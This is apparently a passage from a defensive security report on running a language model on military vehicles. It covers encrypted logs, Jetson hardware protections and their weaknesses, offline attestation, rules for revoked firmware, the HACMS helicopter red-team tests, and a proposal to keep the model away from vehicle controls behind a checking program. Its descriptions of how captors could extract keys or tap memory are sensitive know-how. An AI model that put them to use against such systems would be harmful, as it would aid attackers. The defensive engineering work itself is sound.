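The agency, not the supplier, should set the date, for the same reason it refused an expiring policy on its own servers. The agency can better protect old prompts and answers by having the vehicle encrypt its logs with headquarters' public key. The vehicle never holds the private key, so a captor can't read old logs even with full control of the computer.

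Electronic equipment also gives off faint radio signals that can reveal the data it is processing. In 1985, Wim van Eck showed that a receiver could reconstruct the picture on a computer screen from a distance. Protection against this, usually called TEMPEST, includes shielding, filters on power lines, and separation between wires carrying secret data and wires that leave the protected area. Shielding adds weight and can trap heat, which is another reason to choose a small model.

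Radio transmissions can give away a vehicle's position, so a commander may order radio silence, during which the vehicle can receive but not transmit.

### What embedded AI processors protect

Jetson computers have several of the protections a field system needs, but apparently not a confidential mode for the GPU. NVIDIA's *Security* lists secure boot, disk encryption and rollback protection, which stops someone from reinstalling an older version of the software. NVIDIA's *Memory Encryption* says that Jetson Orin and Thor computers also encrypt their main memory by default.

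Jetson's memory encryption uses 128-bit AES, while the NSA's current rules for national security systems require 256-bit keys. Its AES-XTS mode also has the repeated-ciphertext weakness that TEE.fail exploited on servers. NVIDIA's page doesn't mention any check for altered or outdated memory. Jetson's memory chips are soldered down, so an interposer made for a memory slot won't fit, but an attacker with a laboratory could still tap the connections.

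Jetson's TEE runs on Arm TrustZone, which divides the processor into a "secure world" for small trusted programs and a "normal world" for everything else. NVIDIA's *OP-TEE* describes the operating system that runs in the secure world. The secure world is a good place for keys, but the language model usually runs in the normal world with Linux and the GPU driver. Anyone who takes over Linux could therefore read the prompts and weights.

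According to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Enabling NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) and TDISP on Jetson AGX Thor*, confidential computing seems to be unsupported on Thor and available only on separate GPUs. The agency should ask NVIDIA to confirm this in writing. A forward post with a generator could instead use an RTX PRO 6000, which offers confidential mode and encrypted video memory but can draw up to 600 watts.

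For attestation, Jetson has a trusted platform module (TPM) that records and signs start-up measurements. NVIDIA's *Firmware TPM* explains that this TPM is software running inside OP-TEE, so a flaw in OP-TEE could expose its signing keys. The manufacturer must also give each device its own identity certificate. Industry EMEA's *Hardware Security Integration for Autonomous Physical Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes using a separate Infineon TPM chip with Thor instead. The separate chip is the better choice for the agency, but it doesn't isolate the model any more than the built-in TPM does.

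### Attestation without a network

A vehicle can carry its own verifier in the tamper-resistant module that holds the keys. Before departure, the agency loads the module with approved measurements, the makers' certificates, a list of revoked versions and a signed release policy. When the main computer starts, the module sends it a random challenge, checks the signed report it gets back and releases the key if everything matches. NVIDIA's *Device-Side Operations* describes a similar check of Jetson's start-up measurements against a stored "golden" list.

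Remote attestation can catch altered software, such as a program someone installed from a USB stick during maintenance. But the verifier's list can become outdated, and a fresh report may contain old measurements. *Freshness Nonces for Remote Attestation* (Tschofenig, 2026) points out that a new challenge doesn't make the device measure everything again. A computer that has run for 30 days may still be reporting what it loaded on day 1, so the crew should restart it regularly.

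The IETF describes three ways to establish freshness: synchronised clocks, random challenges and epoch identifiers, which a central source sends at intervals. A clock can drift without a network, and a challenge from headquarters requires a reply. An epoch identifier can arrive by one-way broadcast, so it suits a vehicle under radio silence. *Epoch Markers* (2026), an IETF draft, defines a format for these messages that doesn't require the receiver to have a trusted clock. An enemy could jam the broadcast, though, and the vehicle might not be able to tell jamming from ordinary signal loss.

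#### A 30-day disconnection

Suppose a vehicle leaves with firmware version 7 and an up-to-date revocation list, then loses contact for 30 days. At the end of day 10, headquarters learns that anyone holding the device can use a flaw in version 7 to extract its keys. Headquarters revokes that version, but the vehicle doesn't receive the message.

Let D be the length of the disconnection, r the day of the revocation, and L the greatest age of list that the verifier will accept. Then

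days without the model = max(0, D − L)

days on revoked firmware = max(0, min(L, D) − r)

| Rule | Days without the model | Days on revoked firmware | What a captor could take after day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and erase all keys after 7 days | 23 | 0 | Encrypted files |
| Accept the list for 14 days, then erase all keys | 16 | 4 | Everything until day 14, then encrypted files |
| Accept the list for 30 days | 0 | 20 | Everything |
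| Erase the key to restricted documents after 7 days, but keep the general model running | 0 | 20 | The general model and its adapter |

The last rule is best for most patrols because the crew can still translate messages, but a captor can't read the most sensitive files. The rule works only if those files are in a separate search index with its own key. If the agency had trained the adapter on them, erasing the index's key would still leave traces of them in the adapter.

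A broadcast could shorten the time that equipment runs revoked firmware. At 1,200 bits per second, a revocation notice with a 4,627-byte post-quantum signature would take a little over 31 seconds to send, but a 200-megabyte firmware update would take about 15 days. The crew could therefore learn that the firmware is unsafe long before they can replace it.

The policy should tell the crew in advance how to respond to a security flaw. If an attacker needs physical possession of the device to exploit the flaw, the crew can keep using the device under guard and erase the keys if capture looks likely. If an attacker can exploit the flaw by radio, or through text given to the model, the crew should turn the model off. Navigation, radios and defensive equipment must keep working without the model, or an enemy could disable the vehicle by jamming the broadcasts.

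When the vehicle returns, technicians should inspect it for tampering, install version 8 and check its attestation before loading new keys. If they find signs of tampering, the agency should assume that someone copied everything on board.

### Verified software in a military helicopter

The best evidence that verified software can protect military vehicles comes from HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its main test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that professional attackers broke into the original version within an hour.

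The helicopter had a flight computer that controlled the aircraft and a mission computer that handled communications and the camera. The mission computer ran one large program on Linux, so a break-in through the camera could spread. Boeing's engineers put that program in a virtual machine on seL4, the verified kernel, and then split it into isolated parts. They rewrote critical parts in Ivory, a language that prevents memory errors, but left the camera software on ordinary Linux. A separate component checked the data the camera software sent.

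The attackers had all the source code and documentation. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, they spent six weeks trying to break into the new system and failed. The team then gave them access to the camera's virtual machine, but they couldn't get out of it. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* says this access included full administrator rights.

In February 2017, the team repeated the test in flight with people on board. Rogue camera software tried to change the helicopter's route, and an infected USB device tried to spread a virus from the data logger, but neither made the flight unsafe.

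This is strong evidence that isolation can contain a break-in, but DARPA overstates it by saying the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera's partition. The kernel's proof didn't cover timing channels, and only an informal argument linked the proofs to the security of the whole aircraft. Radio jamming was out of scope. The flight computer still ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without such a proof, and the team relied on the mission computer to protect it.

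Cofer and colleagues also assumed that every command from an authorised user was legitimate, even one that would crash the helicopter. Under that assumption, any command from a language model with permission to issue them would count as legitimate too. The agency should instead treat the model like the camera software, giving it no direct access to vehicle controls and having a small trusted program check its messages.

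#### Programmes after HACMS

DARPA's later programmes try to make these methods usable by ordinary engineers. *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering* (Cofer, 2022) describes tools that add protections to a system's design and generate trusted components from specifications. DARPA's *PROVERS* programme aims to reduce the work of repairing proofs when software changes.

A PROVERS team has run existing software for a group of surveillance drones, unmodified, in a virtual machine on seL4. Collins Aerospace (2025) reports that the software completed a mission in a simulation connected to real hardware. This shows that the software can work while isolated, but the team hasn't reported an attack test like the one on Little Bird. Collins Aerospace (2026) also describes using language models to draft specifications for parsers, the programs that read incoming data. People can inspect a specification more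 easily than finished code.

The next large test is on the MQ-9 Reaper drone. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) says that testing a typical software upgrade for an older weapon system can take 12 to 18 months, and that the project will measure the cost, time and expertise the new tools require. DARPA announced the project in June 2025 and expected such projects to last about 24 months, so the full results probably won't arrive before mid-2027.

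### Correct and lawful use

Isolation and attestation don't make a model's answers correct. Suppose the vehicle's model mistakes an ambulance for a rocket launcher. Its message has the right format, the coordinates are inside the patrol area and the software matches its approved measurement, so every security check passes. The agency has to test accuracy separately, with the accents, damaged equipment and poor images that crews will encounter.

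These measures also do not make an attack lawful. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. Commanders remain responsible for those judgements, which depend on facts outside the computer. A signed log can help investigators establish which model the crew used and what its inputs and outputs were, if the vehicle or a copy of the log is recovered.
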